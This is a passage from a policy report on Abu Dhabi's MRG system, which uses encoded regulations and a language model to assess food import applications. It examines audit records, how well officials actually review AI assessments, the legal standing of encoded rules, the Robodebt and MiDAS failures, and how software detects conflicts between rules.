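|---|---|---|
| Version of the rule | Article 12(1) as in force on 10 May, with the version of its encoding | The system applied an amendment too early, or the code doesn't match the text |
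| Facts used | Expiry date of 29 June, with the part of the label it came from | The system misread the date |
| Model version | The exact release, with its instructions and the clauses it received | The model never received the exemption, or that release had a known fault |
| Official's name | The person who decided, with the time and the reasons | The official overlooked evidence or had no authority to decide |

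"Facts used" has to include outside information, such as the list of approved slaughterhouses as it stood when the system checked it. If the ministry added a slaughterhouse that afternoon, a refusal based on the morning's list would look like a mistake to anyone who searched the list later. The record should also include the conditions that the shipment passed and any assessment that the official overruled. ADAFSA needs the same record for approvals so that it can find every affected shipment if someone discovers an error in a rule months later.

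ADAFSA has to save each output when the system produces it, because recording the model's version number doesn't guarantee that anyone can repeat the assessment later. OpenAI retires old models, and even the same model may give a different answer the next time. The record should also contain enough for another official to reach the result from the clause and the facts without using the model.

The public accounts don't specify who can see the trace. Officials presumably can, since they make the final decision. Importers will find it hard to use any right of appeal if they receive only a clause number with the refusal and ADAFSA keeps the rest of the record to itself.

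## The official's final decision

The record of an assessment should name the official who made the decision, but this helps an importer only if that official examined the file. Abu Dhabi has promised that officials will be accountable for final decisions, but it has not explained how much of each file they will read first.

### What the government has promised

The official statement, as carried by Gulf News, promises that officials "retain oversight and accountability for final decisions". Stanciuc paraphrases this as officials making the final decisions, and Free Press Journal has a similar version, but the original wording is a little looser. A manager who approves the encoded rules and answers for every result would also be accountable, even without reading any applications. During the pilot an official probably approves each application, but the government could end that practice without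 breaking the promise as written.

Only CairoScene reports two further limits. People will continue to make the judgements in complex cases, and the system "is not intended to make autonomous decisions" in high-stakes areas or where the result would materially affect someone's rights, eligibility or access to essential services. This wording does not prohibit such decisions, and it leaves room for the system to decide alone in all other cases.

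Nobody has defined "complex", "high-stakes" or "materially". CairoScene lists freelance licensing among the planned uses, and refusing a licence can stop someone from working legally, so a refusal would seem to affect eligibility. One sensible reading is that software may approve an application but only a person may refuse it. That would protect applicants but not people who eat imported food, because the danger to them comes from wrong approvals.

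If the system also sorts files into routine and complex, one misreading can cause both a wrong assessment and a "routine" label, so the file never reaches the person who might have noticed the error.

DGE officials have described the general approach. In Yovchev's interview *TAMM & AI in Government* (2026), Wesam Lootah described deciding, for each use of AI, which parts of the work AI only assists with and which a person controls completely. DGE has not published those decisions for MRG. Ruba Al Hassan told Rashid that diagnosis remains the doctor's job "because the doctor can add context". An import official can also add context, for example by remembering that an exporter changed slaughterhouses last month, but only if the official has enough time to think about the file.

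The rest of the government is moving towards less human involvement. TAMM processes more than 17 million transactions a year, and Lootah says 96% of them are completed autonomously. Many of these are presumably payments and renewals that need no judgement. In an interview for *%95 نسبة إنجاز موظفي حكومة أبوظبي التدريب على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (Bayoumi, 2026), DGE's chairman, Al Kuttab, described a government with AI at the core of every decision by 2027.

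### Reading 1,000 applications

The reported aim is to approve routine applications within minutes, at any time of day. Careful review at that speed is possible only if ADAFSA has enough officials. A hypothetical example gives an idea of how many it would need.

Suppose 1,000 applications arrive and 20 break a rule. The system misses 10% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980.

| | Breaks a rule | Meets the rules | Total |
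|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Passed | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Suppose also that a careful reading takes 15 minutes and that the official who does it never makes a mistake. ADAFSA could then organise the work in several ways:

| Files that officials read | Number | Hours | Bad files approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 250 | 0 |
| Flagged files only | 67 | 17 | 2 |
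| Flagged files and a random 5% of the rest | 114 | 29 | 1.9 on average |

Reading every file fits the promise best, but it saves time only if the assessment makes each file quicker to read. It is also a poor use of time, as any manager with a backlog will notice. The 67 flagged files take 17 hours to read and contain 18 violations, while the 933 passed files take 233 hours and contain two.

If officials read only the flagged files, software can approve the other 93% within minutes, at any hour. This arrangement fits the reported aim best, but no official decides those 933 applications in the ordinary sense of the word. If an official approved them in a batch with one click, that would only add a name to the record.

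A random sample of the passed files catches very few violations, but it can reveal that the system has got worse. Over 12,000 applications, a 5% sample would contain about one violation if the system missed a tenth of all violations, and about six if it missed half. This would be a slow way to detect the change, but ADAFSA could speed it up by sampling more heavily from risky foods such as chicken.

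#### Why reviewers of passed files stop looking

An official who reads 25 passed files a day will come across a bad one about every 19 working days, so an official who approves them all unread will be right 99.8% of the time. A supervisor will see almost no difference between their decisions, and the official who doesn't read the files will be much faster. Experience won't correct the habit, because officials will usually never hear about the violations they miss.

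In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, largely because they gave up sooner. Reading certificates is a different task, so these percentages may not apply. But violations among the certificates the system passed are about five times rarer than tools were in the 1% condition, and the official has also just read that the system found nothing wrong.

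The problem is milder for flagged files. About one in four contains a real violation, which is often enough to keep most people reading.

### How well people check automated advice

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a computer. Others require that an official be free to overrule the computer, or that the human contribution be "meaningful". Abu Dhabi's promise resembles the policies that require officials to be free to overrule the computer.

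Green concluded that most people cannot do what these policies ask of them. They tend to defer to bad advice, and when they overrule the computer, they often replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Green also thinks the policies do harm, because the presence of a person makes a faulty system seem acceptable and shifts the blame from the agency and vendor to a junior official. Green proposes that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before using the system, and that the public should have a chance to review that evidence.

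Much of Green's evidence comes from predictions that nobody can check when they are made, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. An official can check an expiry date in seconds if the screen shows the right part of the label, so review of food imports should work better than review of risk scores. Green's point about evidence still applies, since ADAFSA could measure how well its officials' review works but has not published a result.

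#### Michigan's fraud system

The best-known comparison of cases with and without human involvement comes from the failure of MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which the state's unemployment agency introduced in October 2013. MiDAS searched for mismatches between the records of claimants and employers, sent questionnaires to the people it flagged, and could treat a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. Many never saw the questionnaire. The agency demanded the benefits back, with penalties of up to four times the amount.

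The agency ended the fully automated findings in 2015 and later reviewed its fraud cases from those years:

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The more familiar figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 computer-only cases. Overlap Podcast's *Digital Qualified Immunity* (2026) cites that figure and the state's $20 million settlement.

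The figures show that an agency can have people in the process and still be wrong in almost half of its accusations. Human involvement may have halved the error rate, but the agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so the cases they handled may have been clearer to begin with. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from investigating a case to clicking a button.

As a rough illustration, if ADAFSA's officials upheld all 18 correct flags in the example and 44% of their refusals were wrong, they would also refuse about 14 lawful shipments. This is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because MiDAS was an unusually bad system and its staff were under exceptional pressure.

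#### Experiments with language models

Language models could make over-reliance worse because they explain themselves fluently. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant secretly set to get some of them wrong. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without an assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Having the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. Paying for correct answers and giving immediate feedback did not remove the pattern. The puzzles were designed to have a tempting wrong answer, and the participants were not officials with a reputation to protect, so wrong advice may reduce accuracy less in officials' work.

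Links to sources seem to help people reject wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested 308 people on factual questions. An explanation made them more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong, but they accepted fewer wrong answers when the model gave sources. This somewhat supports MRG's use of links to the governing rule. The links will help less when the system cites a real clause but misses an exception to it.

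The design of the screen can also affect the official's decision. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 people a labelling task with AI suggestions. Participants who had to correct the errors they reported accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to report them. If an ADAFSA official can agree with one click but has to write a paragraph to disagree, they will probably accept more wrong suggestions too. People who were sceptical of AI also found more errors than enthusiasts did, so the government's efforts to make its staff enthusiastic about AI may make them less likely to catch its mistakes.

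People don't always over-rely on algorithms. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, in which participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. That is reassuring about algorithms in particular, though people can also defer too much to human experts.

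### Comparing the system with unaided officials

Officials working without AI also miss things, and they disagree with each other. Daniel Ho tested this with food safety inspectors in King County, Washington, for *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017). Pairs of inspectors visited restaurants together but recorded violations separately, and they disagreed about 60% of the time. Document checks require less judgement than kitchen inspections, but ADAFSA's officials may also have disagreed with each other before the pilot.

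An unaided official also faces the problem of rare violations, since only 20 of the 1,000 files are bad. Suppose such an official catches 70% of them, or 14. Officials who read only the flagged files would do equally well if they upheld 14 of the 18 correct flags, or 78%, which seems achievable. They would also need only 17 hours instead of 250. Leaving the passed files unread could therefore be a reasonable choice, provided the government admits the choice and measures how many violations get through.

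Adding a person to a decision doesn't always improve it. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations did better where people were more accurate than the AI on their own. This suggests giving officials the questions they are good at, such as whether a label is misleading, rather than asking them to repeat the system's date arithmetic.

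If the government does want officials to read the passed files, several methods could keep the reading real:

- **Planted test cases.** Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tell the screener. ADAFSA could add 20 faulty files, each with a "met" assessment, to the 933. An official reading 25 a day would then find something wrong about every two days instead of once a month, and the agency would learn what share its officials catch. Planted files need realistic errors, such as a missing exception, or officials will only get better at spotting the fakes. The software also has to keep a planted file from releasing any goods.
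- **Random audits.** Another official rechecks some finished files without seeing the assessment or the first decision. An auditor who can see both will tend to agree with them.
- **Rotation.** EU rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing. Document review probably doesn't need such short shifts, but officials could alternate between flagged files, passed files and a few that they decide without any assessment. The last group would also keep up their skill, which they will need when the system is down.

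All of these take time. Planted cases and audits would add perhaps a few hours per 1,000 applications, far less than the 233 hours that officials would otherwise spend reading passed files with fading attention.

As of early December 2026, Abu Dhabi had not announced planted cases, random audits or rotation for MRG, or said whether officials read every file. The links to rules are the only announced feature that would directly help an official disagree with an assessment. The rate at which officials overrule the system would be useful but ambiguous, because a rate near zero could mean that the system is excellent or that officials aren't checking its assessments. Only planted cases or blind audits can show which is true.

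### What training the staff receive

By August 2026, over 95% of the Abu Dhabi government's more than 30,000 employees had completed comprehensive AI courses, according to the DGE figures that Bayoumi reports. In October the government announced another programme, AiNative. The National's *Abu Dhabi launches major training programme to teach AI skills* (2026) describes it as open to citizens and residents as well as government employees. The National's *AI works best when everyone is able to use it* (2026) gives the number of employees it will cover as 20,000, while a CairoScene headline gives 23,000. OpenAI, Microsoft and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence helped to develop the training. OpenAI should know better than most where its models fail, but it also benefits if officials trust them.

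Most of the training seems to be about using AI. The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) offered courses and certificates alongside its rollout of Microsoft 365 Copilot to 35,000 staff, so that employees can use the tools "responsibly, securely, and to maximum effect". At a DGE event in November, more than 200 senior leaders from 46 government bodies built over 250 AI agents, according to Al Ittihad's *أبوظبي تؤهّل القيادات الحكومية لتسريع التحوّل القائم على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) reports that a separate federal programme will train more than 80,000 employees in agentic AI with the companies' help. The coverage found so far mentions no course in checking MRG's assessments, though ADAFSA may well run one internally.

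General training may not keep people from being misled by a wrong assessment. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Doctors who received sound advice throughout scored 84.9%, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have reduced the effect of the errors, but it didn't eliminate it.

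Practice on the actual task would probably help more. ADAFSA could attach assessments with known errors to old import files, ask the officials who will use the system to find the errors, and show them the answers immediately afterwards. It could later use the same files as the first planted test cases.

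## The legal standing of the encoded rules

An official who overrules an assessment may be disagreeing with the encoded rule itself, and then has to know whether to follow that rule or the published regulation. Abu Dhabi has not said which one takes precedence. Presumably the published regulation does, since nobody has announced a law giving the encoded version any force, but that resolves only the easy cases.

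If a programmer reversed the comparison sign in the invented article 12, the code would clearly be wrong. The case of the cheese that arrives on 1 May and expires on 30 June is harder, because whether it passes depends on how the code counts days, which the regulation doesn't specify. An importer whose cheese fails will want to know whether the counting method is a programmer's working assumption, ADAFSA's official view, or the law.

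| Status of the encoded rule | Who can depart from its reading | What a refused importer can argue |
|---|---|---|
| Internal aid | The official handling the file, or a court | The regulation means something else |
| Official but non-binding interpretation | An official who gives reasons, or a court | The reading is wrong, or ADAFSA didn't follow its own published reading |
| Law | Mainly the body that made the rule, by amending it | The system ran the code on the wrong facts, or the code conflicts with a higher law |

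Other governments haven't settled the matter either. In 2020, the OECD listed the legal status of machine-consumable laws among the unresolved questions about rules as code.

### An internal aid

An encoded rule could serve as an internal checklist with no legal force. ADAFSA could then correct a mistake the day someone found it, without any legal procedure, and an official who read the regulation differently from the encoded rule could follow the regulation. This status best fits the announced design, in which software assists officials, who make the decisions.

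An aid can work like a rule even if no one has adopted it as one. If officials accept nearly every assessment, the programmer's way of counting days decides nearly every borderline cheese case, and importers can't challenge an interpretation they have never seen. An essay in Law School Policy Review's *LSPR's Blog Symposium on "Rules as Code"* (2025) points out that coders who fill gaps in legislation "lack constitutional authority and accountability". Having a regulator's lawyers approve each choice would answer part of this objection, but it would make coders accountable only within the regulator.

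### An official interpretation

The government could instead publish the encoded rules as its own reading of the regulations and leave the courts free to disagree. The OECD's *Cracking the Code* (2020) proposes something similar, a government-made version that mirrors the written rules and doesn't replace legislators or judges.

The drafting office of Jersey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, has worked out this option in the most detail. In Jersey's States Assembly's *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026), the office compares coded rules with the explanatory notes it already writes for new laws, which have lower status than the law but carry some weight and can sometimes serve as evidence in court. It would divide the work into layers:

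- The drafting office publishes the bare logic of the law, adding nothing that isn't in the text.
- The department that administers the law publishes a fuller version with its own interpretations, and accepts the risk that a court will reject them.
- Private firms build on both versions for their clients, adding more assumptions and taking more risk.

For article 12, the bottom layer would contain the shelf-life test and the re-export exemption but leave the method of counting days blank. ADAFSA's layer would supply that method. An importer could then see that the method came from ADAFSA, not the regulation, and was therefore open to challenge.

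The main weakness is what happens to people who rely on a mistake in the published code. Suppose the code approves a cheese, the importer ships it, and an official correctly refuses it under the regulation. The OECD asks whether the government would then be liable but doesn't answer. If the government disclaims all liability, importers have little reason to trust the code, but if it accepts liability, it might publish very little. A sensible compromise would be to waive penalties for anyone who followed the published version in good faith, while still keeping unsafe food out.

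### Law in its own right

A legislature could also enact the code. The OECD describes a proposal for trade law in which a statute would contain tables of rules that software can run, either in a schedule or by reference to an official online source. Legislatures already enact similar material, such as tariff tables and tax formulas. Enacting the code would give traders certainty, because they could test the same rules that legally applied to them.

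In *Legislation as Code for New Zealand* (2021), Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes argue against enacting code as law. They think it would weaken the courts and give the executive too much power, according to the New Zealand Law Foundation's *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021). Courts are responsible for interpreting legislation, but code already contains an interpretation, usually made by people who work for the executive. Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes still want governments to build computational models of the law, as long as the models stay subordinate to the written text.

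Giving code the force of law also raises practical objections. Few legislators can read code, so most would be voting on someone else's description of it. A reversed comparison sign would be law until the legislature amended it, and a compiler update could change the law's effect without a vote. If the prose version were also law, the two could conflict, and another rule would have to determine which prevailed. Jersey's drafters don't expect any legislature to enact code as law.

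For MRG, a published but non-binding interpretation seems the best of these. It leaves officials free to disagree, as the government has promised, and lets importers see the interpretation they may face. But Abu Dhabi hasn't committed to publishing it.

### Words with no fixed edge

The main objection from legal theory is that legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and it applies whatever the code's formal status. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it's unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. A dictionary won't settle the question, because the people who made the rule never considered it. Hart called this feature of general words "open texture". Until an unexpected case arises, legislators haven't decided how to balance the aims it brings into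 conflict, such as quiet in the park and children's pleasure in playing there.

Food law has many such words. "Fit for human consumption" clearly includes fresh meat and excludes rotten meat, but a hard cheese with a little harmless mould on its rind could fall on either side, and the answer may depend on whether the buyer is a shop or a factory that will trim it. An official can decide that case when it arises, whereas a programmer who writes "visible mould: reject" has decided it in advance for every cheese, including blue cheese, which is supposed to be mouldy. Someone would soon add an exception for blue cheese, but the next unforeseen food would raise the same problem.

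The Conversation's *Rules as code will let computers apply laws and regulations* explains that making a rule actionable by machine also means coding an interpretation of it. Programmers can't avoid this by being literal. In the Australian copyright experiment, legally trained coders encoded the same sections differently, so the choice of interpreter matters. The OECD quotes a critic named McIntyre, who goes further and argues that coded legislation replaces the evolving values of judges with the values of the programmer.

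#### Hildebrandt's argument

The legal scholar Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, goes further and argues that code changes the nature of a legal rule. In Hildebrandt's view, people can always read a written rule in more than one way, so anyone affected by it can contest the government's reading, and an independent court then has to choose a reading and give reasons. Hildebrandt considers this ability to contest a rule's meaning part of the rule of law.

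Writing a rule as code removes the ambiguity from the start. Normally, a legislature enacts a rule, officials later apply it, and courts settle disputes over its meaning. According to Hildebrandt, code does all of this "in one stroke", because the programmer who fixes the meaning also fixes the result in every future case. Hildebrandt describes this as freezing the future and scaling the past. The code covers only situations that someone anticipated, and it applies those past judgements to all later cases. Adding more branches doesn't solve the problem, because people change their behaviour in response to the rules. The only real solution would be to restore flexible terms such as "unreasonable" and have a person apply them.

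Hildebrandt suggests that a decision by an official who uses decision-support software might still count as automated if the official doesn't really understand the result or lacks the power to depart from it. By that test, whether an ADAFSA decision counts as automated would depend on how the official's screen works and how much time the official has, as well as on who signs.

#### Replies to the objection

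One response is to leave the vague terms to people. The code can check that a health certificate exists and is recent enough, then prompt an official to decide whether the packaging is suitable. Jersey's drafters favour this approach, in which software guides people to the questions they need to decide rather than answering for them. It works well for food imports, where many rules concern dates and documents. But even terms that look precise, such as "two months" and "on arrival", can be ambiguous when a ship docks at midnight, so a team can encode an ambiguous term without noticing.

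Another reply, which the OECD makes in response to McIntyre, is that government agencies already fix meanings in advance. Their staff use manuals to decide common cases, and their existing software contains readings of the law that few outsiders have seen. If ADAFSA has a manual with a rule to count from the day after manufacture, replacing it with published code would make that reading easier to find and challenge. This is the stronger reply, but it succeeds only if the government publishes the code. Officials can also ignore a manual when it produces a silly result, which is harder once a system has marked the file "not met".

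Hildebrandt's objection also depends on the design. If a language model interprets the regulation anew for each application, nobody has fixed the meaning of "suitable packaging" in advance, and the model can respond to a new kind of packaging much as a person would. The importer can then object instead that something other than an official or a court has interpreted the law, perhaps differently from last week, leaving no fixed interpretation to challenge.

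### Robodebt

Code can also do exactly what an agency wants and still lack any basis in law. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a clear example. It was meant to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits and recover the money.

The law based a person's benefit on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records mostly showed earnings over longer periods, often a whole year. The welfare department's software divided a year's earnings evenly across 26 fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported at the time, and treated the difference as evidence of an overpayment. People who disagreed had to prove their actual earnings, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier.

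Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and then claimed benefits for 13 fortnights with no earnings. Their A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would count A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The arithmetic is correct and the person reported everything honestly, but the software used an average where the law required actual earnings.

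In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the government department responsible for welfare policy advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that ministers approved nevertheless stated that no change in the law was necessary. From March 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that an average did not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and it kept averaging for everyone else. It stopped in November 2019, shortly before conceding in the Federal Court that it had no proper basis for a debt it had claimed from a woman named Deanna Amato.

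The Federal Court later found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Its witnesses included the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The scheme was meant to save money, but by the commission's figures it cost A$971 million and saved A$406 million, a net loss of about A$565 million.

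Most of the usual checks on encoded rules would have missed the problem. The software matched its specification, and a second team working from the same specification would have written the same calculation. Comparing the results with past decisions wouldn't have helped much either, because staff had sometimes used averages by hand before the scheme. To find the problem, someone had to ask which provision allowed the department to use averages. An equivalent mistake at ADAFSA might be a step that estimates a missing slaughter date from the production date. The estimate could be accurate and the assessment could cite a real clause about shelf life, but the regulation might not allow anyone to refuse food based on an estimate.

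The second failure was that each successful appeal to the tribunal corrected one person's debt but did not change how debts were calculated. If an importer persuades a court that ADAFSA has misread a rule, someone has to correct the encoded rule and look for other importers affected by the same misreading.

### The position in Abu Dhabi

Arabic is the official language of the UAE under article 7 of its constitution, and courts treat the Arabic text of a law as authoritative. An encoding made from an English translation would therefore not bind a judge.

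The publication requirements for laws also make it difficult to argue that MRG's encoded versions are law. Article 111 of the constitution requires the federal government to publish its laws in the Official Gazette within two weeks of signature, and they normally take effect a month after publication. Abu Dhabi has its own gazette for the emirate's laws. No one has announced that either gazette will carry encoded rules.

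#### Challenging a refusal

The UAE Cabinet's food resolution provides no appeal against the refusal of a shipment, but Article 41 of the constitution lets anyone complain to the authorities, including the courts, about an infringement of their rights. An importer can also ask ADAFSA to reconsider, and Abu Dhabi's own courts hear administrative cases against the emirate's public bodies.

The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which the UAE has ratified, requires members to allow appeals against customs decisions. It only encourages them to allow appeals against decisions by other border agencies, such as a food regulator.

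In court, the importer of the borderline cheese would argue from the Arabic regulation. The encoded rule would matter mostly as evidence of why ADAFSA refused the cheese, and the judge could reject the rule's way of counting days. But the importer would first have to learn that the counting method was the reason for the refusal.

#### Data protection and automated decisions

The UAE's federal data protection law, Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, gives people a right to object to some automated decisions with legal or serious effects. The law doesn't apply to government data or to government bodies that handle personal data, so it wouldn't help someone dealing with ADAFSA. It also protects only individuals, and most food importers are companies.

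On 8 December 2026, five weeks after the MRG launch, the federal government announced a decree-law on the use of AI by federal bodies. It lets them use AI in making decisions without an amendment to each of the laws they work under, according to Al Amir in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*. Australia took a narrower approach for its patent and trademark office in 2018, amending its patent, trademark and design laws to permit automated decisions and adding rights of review and appeal, according to the OECD.

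The decree-law's main safeguards are these:

- AI may not exercise an agency's discretionary powers, though it may analyse information and make recommendations.
- Agencies must assess the risks before and during use, and provide human oversight in proportion to them.
- Agencies must tell people when AI played a substantive part in preparing a decision that has legal consequences for them.
- Using AI may not weaken existing rights to complain, object or appeal.

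According to the state news agency's Arabic report, disclosure is subject to secrecy and security, and the law preserves rights of appeal only where other legislation already grants them. The government agency can exercise oversight in different ways, so a person need not read every file. The report also describes an exemption for AI that only produces content, analyses information or makes suggestions, and cannot independently choose or carry out a course of action.

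ADAFSA belongs to the emirate, so the decree-law probably doesn't cover it. It might, though, because the law also applies to bodies and people entrusted with tasks connected to government functions, and ADAFSA enforces federal food rules in Abu Dhabi. That wording may be aimed at contractors. Even if the law did cover ADAFSA, a pilot that only suggests a result to an official might be exempt, though a version that approved routine applications by itself would not be.

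The ban on discretion would also leave much of Hart's problem unsolved, because software could still decide whether a label is "misleading". That decision is usually a matter of interpretation, whereas choosing between a warning and a refusal for a minor breach is discretion in the ordinary legal sense. The Cabinet has yet to issue the detailed controls, which may distinguish the two differently.

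Abu Dhabi has not announced an equivalent law for the emirate's own bodies. MRG's promised limits on automation are therefore statements of policy, and it isn't clear that an importer could enforce them in court.

### Whether importers will see the encoded rules

The launch announcement includes no promise to publish the encoded rules, although New South Wales published its coded gaming regulation in 2020. If Abu Dhabi did the same, the largest gain for importers would be that they could check a shipment against the rules before it sails. A cheese importer could enter the planned arrival date, see that the shipment would miss the shelf-life limit by two days, and book an earlier ship. Importers can already do this calculation from the regulation, but they can't be sure that ADAFSA counts the days the same way.

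Small firms would probably benefit most. The OECD cites an estimate that an average customs transaction can involve 200 data elements and 30 parties, and notes that small businesses have particular trouble understanding trade rules. Large importers can pay specialists to track them. If the code were public, one software company could build a checking tool and sell it to hundreds of small importers, and exporters abroad could use it before printing their labels.

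Importers would also find mistakes, because they know their products better than any programmer does and have a financial reason to look for a missing exemption. Australia's Royal Commission recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, explain in plain language how the automation works, and give people a clear way to seek review.

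The rules themselves are already public, so the usual argument against publishing the encoded version, that dishonest importers would learn how to pass, is weak. The argument is stronger for settings that determine how often inspectors open containers or which exporters they watch, and ADAFSA could reasonably keep those secret. It could also publish the encoded rules for a single food, such as chilled cheese, and see whether importers find errors.

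## Finding conflicts between rules and testing changes

Besides their use in checking applications, rules encoded in a common format could help Abu Dhabi's officials find overlaps and conflicts between departments' rules and test proposed changes before introducing them, according to CairoScene. Both uses will take time, since DGE can't compare two departments' rules until it has encoded both.

### The planned uses

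CairoScene names five areas where MRG may go next but gives no order or dates. No official has ranked them by difficulty either, though they probably differ a lot:

| Planned use | What code could check | What needs judgement | Worst likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction permits | Building height, distance from the plot's edge | Whether an unusual design is safe | Approving a dangerous building |
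| Business and freelance licences | Identity, fees, required documents | Which licence a new kind of work needs | Stopping someone from earning a living |
| Data access | Who is asking, how sensitive the data is | Whether the purpose justifies access | Releasing private records |
| Staff rules (HR) | Leave balances, pay grades | Discipline, hardship | Wrongly cutting someone's pay |
| Procurement | Deadlines, spending limits, number of bids | Whether a bid is good value | Giving a contract to the wrong firm |

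Freelance licences look easiest, since most applications should be alike and the government can withdraw a licence approved by mistake. ADAFSA can likewise recall a cheese. Data access may involve fewer rules, but a wrong approval there is the hardest to undo, because nobody can recall a medical record once someone has copied it.

Construction is probably the hardest area, and Abu Dhabi already has an AI system for it. Middle East AI News' *AI to transform Abu Dhabi building permits process* describes Binaa, a platform that gives more than 15 government bodies access to the same project documents. Its first phase covers 20,000 applications a year for private villas, and approval times would fall by up to 70%, according to the announcement. MRG would have to either replace part of Binaa or supply it with rules, and nobody has said which.

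The planned link to TAMM would matter most for projects that need several approvals. Suppose someone wants to open a café and needs a business licence, a food permit and approval for building work. The owner could enter the facts once, and TAMM could check them against all three sets of rules before the owner applies. But if one department counts the whole floor area and another counts only the kitchen, a single figure for "floor area" will be wrong for one of them. The departments would have to agree on definitions first, as they would to find conflicts between their rules.

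### How software finds a conflict

Suppose the food regulator requires fresh juice to be stored at 4°C or below, and another authority requires drinks in glass bottles to be stored at 5°C or above. A shop that sells fresh juice in glass bottles can't obey both. Software could find the problem in four steps:

1. An analyst writes both rules with the same variable, `temperature`, in the same unit.
2. A solver looks for a product that both rules cover, and finds fresh juice in a glass bottle.
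3. For that product, the solver looks for a temperature that is at most 4 and at least 5. It doesn't try every number. The two conditions together imply that 5 is no greater than 4, which is false, so no such temperature exists.
4. The program reports the conflict, with the two clauses and the product.

The second step is easy to leave out. If someone only asks the solver for a situation in which nobody breaks either rule, it can return a carton of milk at 3°C. Neither rule covers milk in a carton, so the answer is correct but doesn't show whether the rules conflict.

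The same method can find circular requirements and overlapping rules. If the municipality won't approve a kitchen until the food regulator has approved it, and the food regulator is waiting for the municipality, the solver will find no order of approvals that works. If a third rule requires all drinks to be stored at 5°C or below, the solver will find no temperature that satisfies the 4°C rule but breaks the 5°C one, so the third rule adds nothing for fresh juice. An official shouldn't delete it for that reason, because it still matters for other drinks.

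A solver checks only the limits it is given. If they were "5°C or below" and "4°C or above", it would report no conflict, because 4.5°C satisfies both. But a shopkeeper whose fridge varies by two degrees could not stay within both limits. The analyst can require a range at least two degrees wide only after someone who knows about fridges has told them about this variation.

### Why real conflicts are harder to find

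Departments rarely use the same words for the same thing. One storage rule might limit the temperature of the juice, while another limits the temperature of the air around it. If the analyst treats these as separate variables, the solver can satisfy both rules with juice at 4°C in air at 5°C and report no conflict, although the juice would soon warm up. If the analyst treats them as the same variable, the solver may report conflicts that don't exist, for example when one rule applies in the delivery van and the other in the shop. Someone has to check each pair of terms that might match.

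Unwritten exceptions cause false alarms. Lawyers normally assume that a specific rule overrides a general one and that a later law overrides an earlier one of the same rank. A solver would flag a ban on animals in food shops and a law that admits guide dogs as contradictory, but few lawyers would see a problem. Federal law also prevails over an emirate's law, so the program needs a record of who issued each rule. It should still report a clash between the two levels, because an official who reads only the emirate's rule will apply the wrong one.

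These false alarms could overwhelm the reviewers. A collection of 1,000 rules contains 499,500 pairs. If software wrongly flagged 1% of them, officials would have to review about 5,000 false alarms. Comparing only rules on the same subject would reduce the number, but it would miss conflicts between subjects, such as a fire rule that requires a door to be unlocked and a security rule that requires the same door to be locked.

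A language model can help match terms and suggest unwritten exceptions. It can also look for conflicts directly in the prose, without any encoding. This is quicker, but the model may be wrong when it reports no conflict, whereas a solver can prove that the encoded rules contain none. It seems sensible to use a model to find likely conflicts and a solver to confirm them. It is unclear from the launch coverage whether MRG does either.

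### STARA and San Francisco's reporting duties

The best-documented use of a language model to clean up a government's rules is in San Francisco, and it involved no executable code. A Stanford University group called RegLab built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), which finds every provision of a certain kind in a large body of law. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Law?*, describe how it works:

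- Software splits the law into its smallest numbered parts, then groups them into passages of about 1,000 words.
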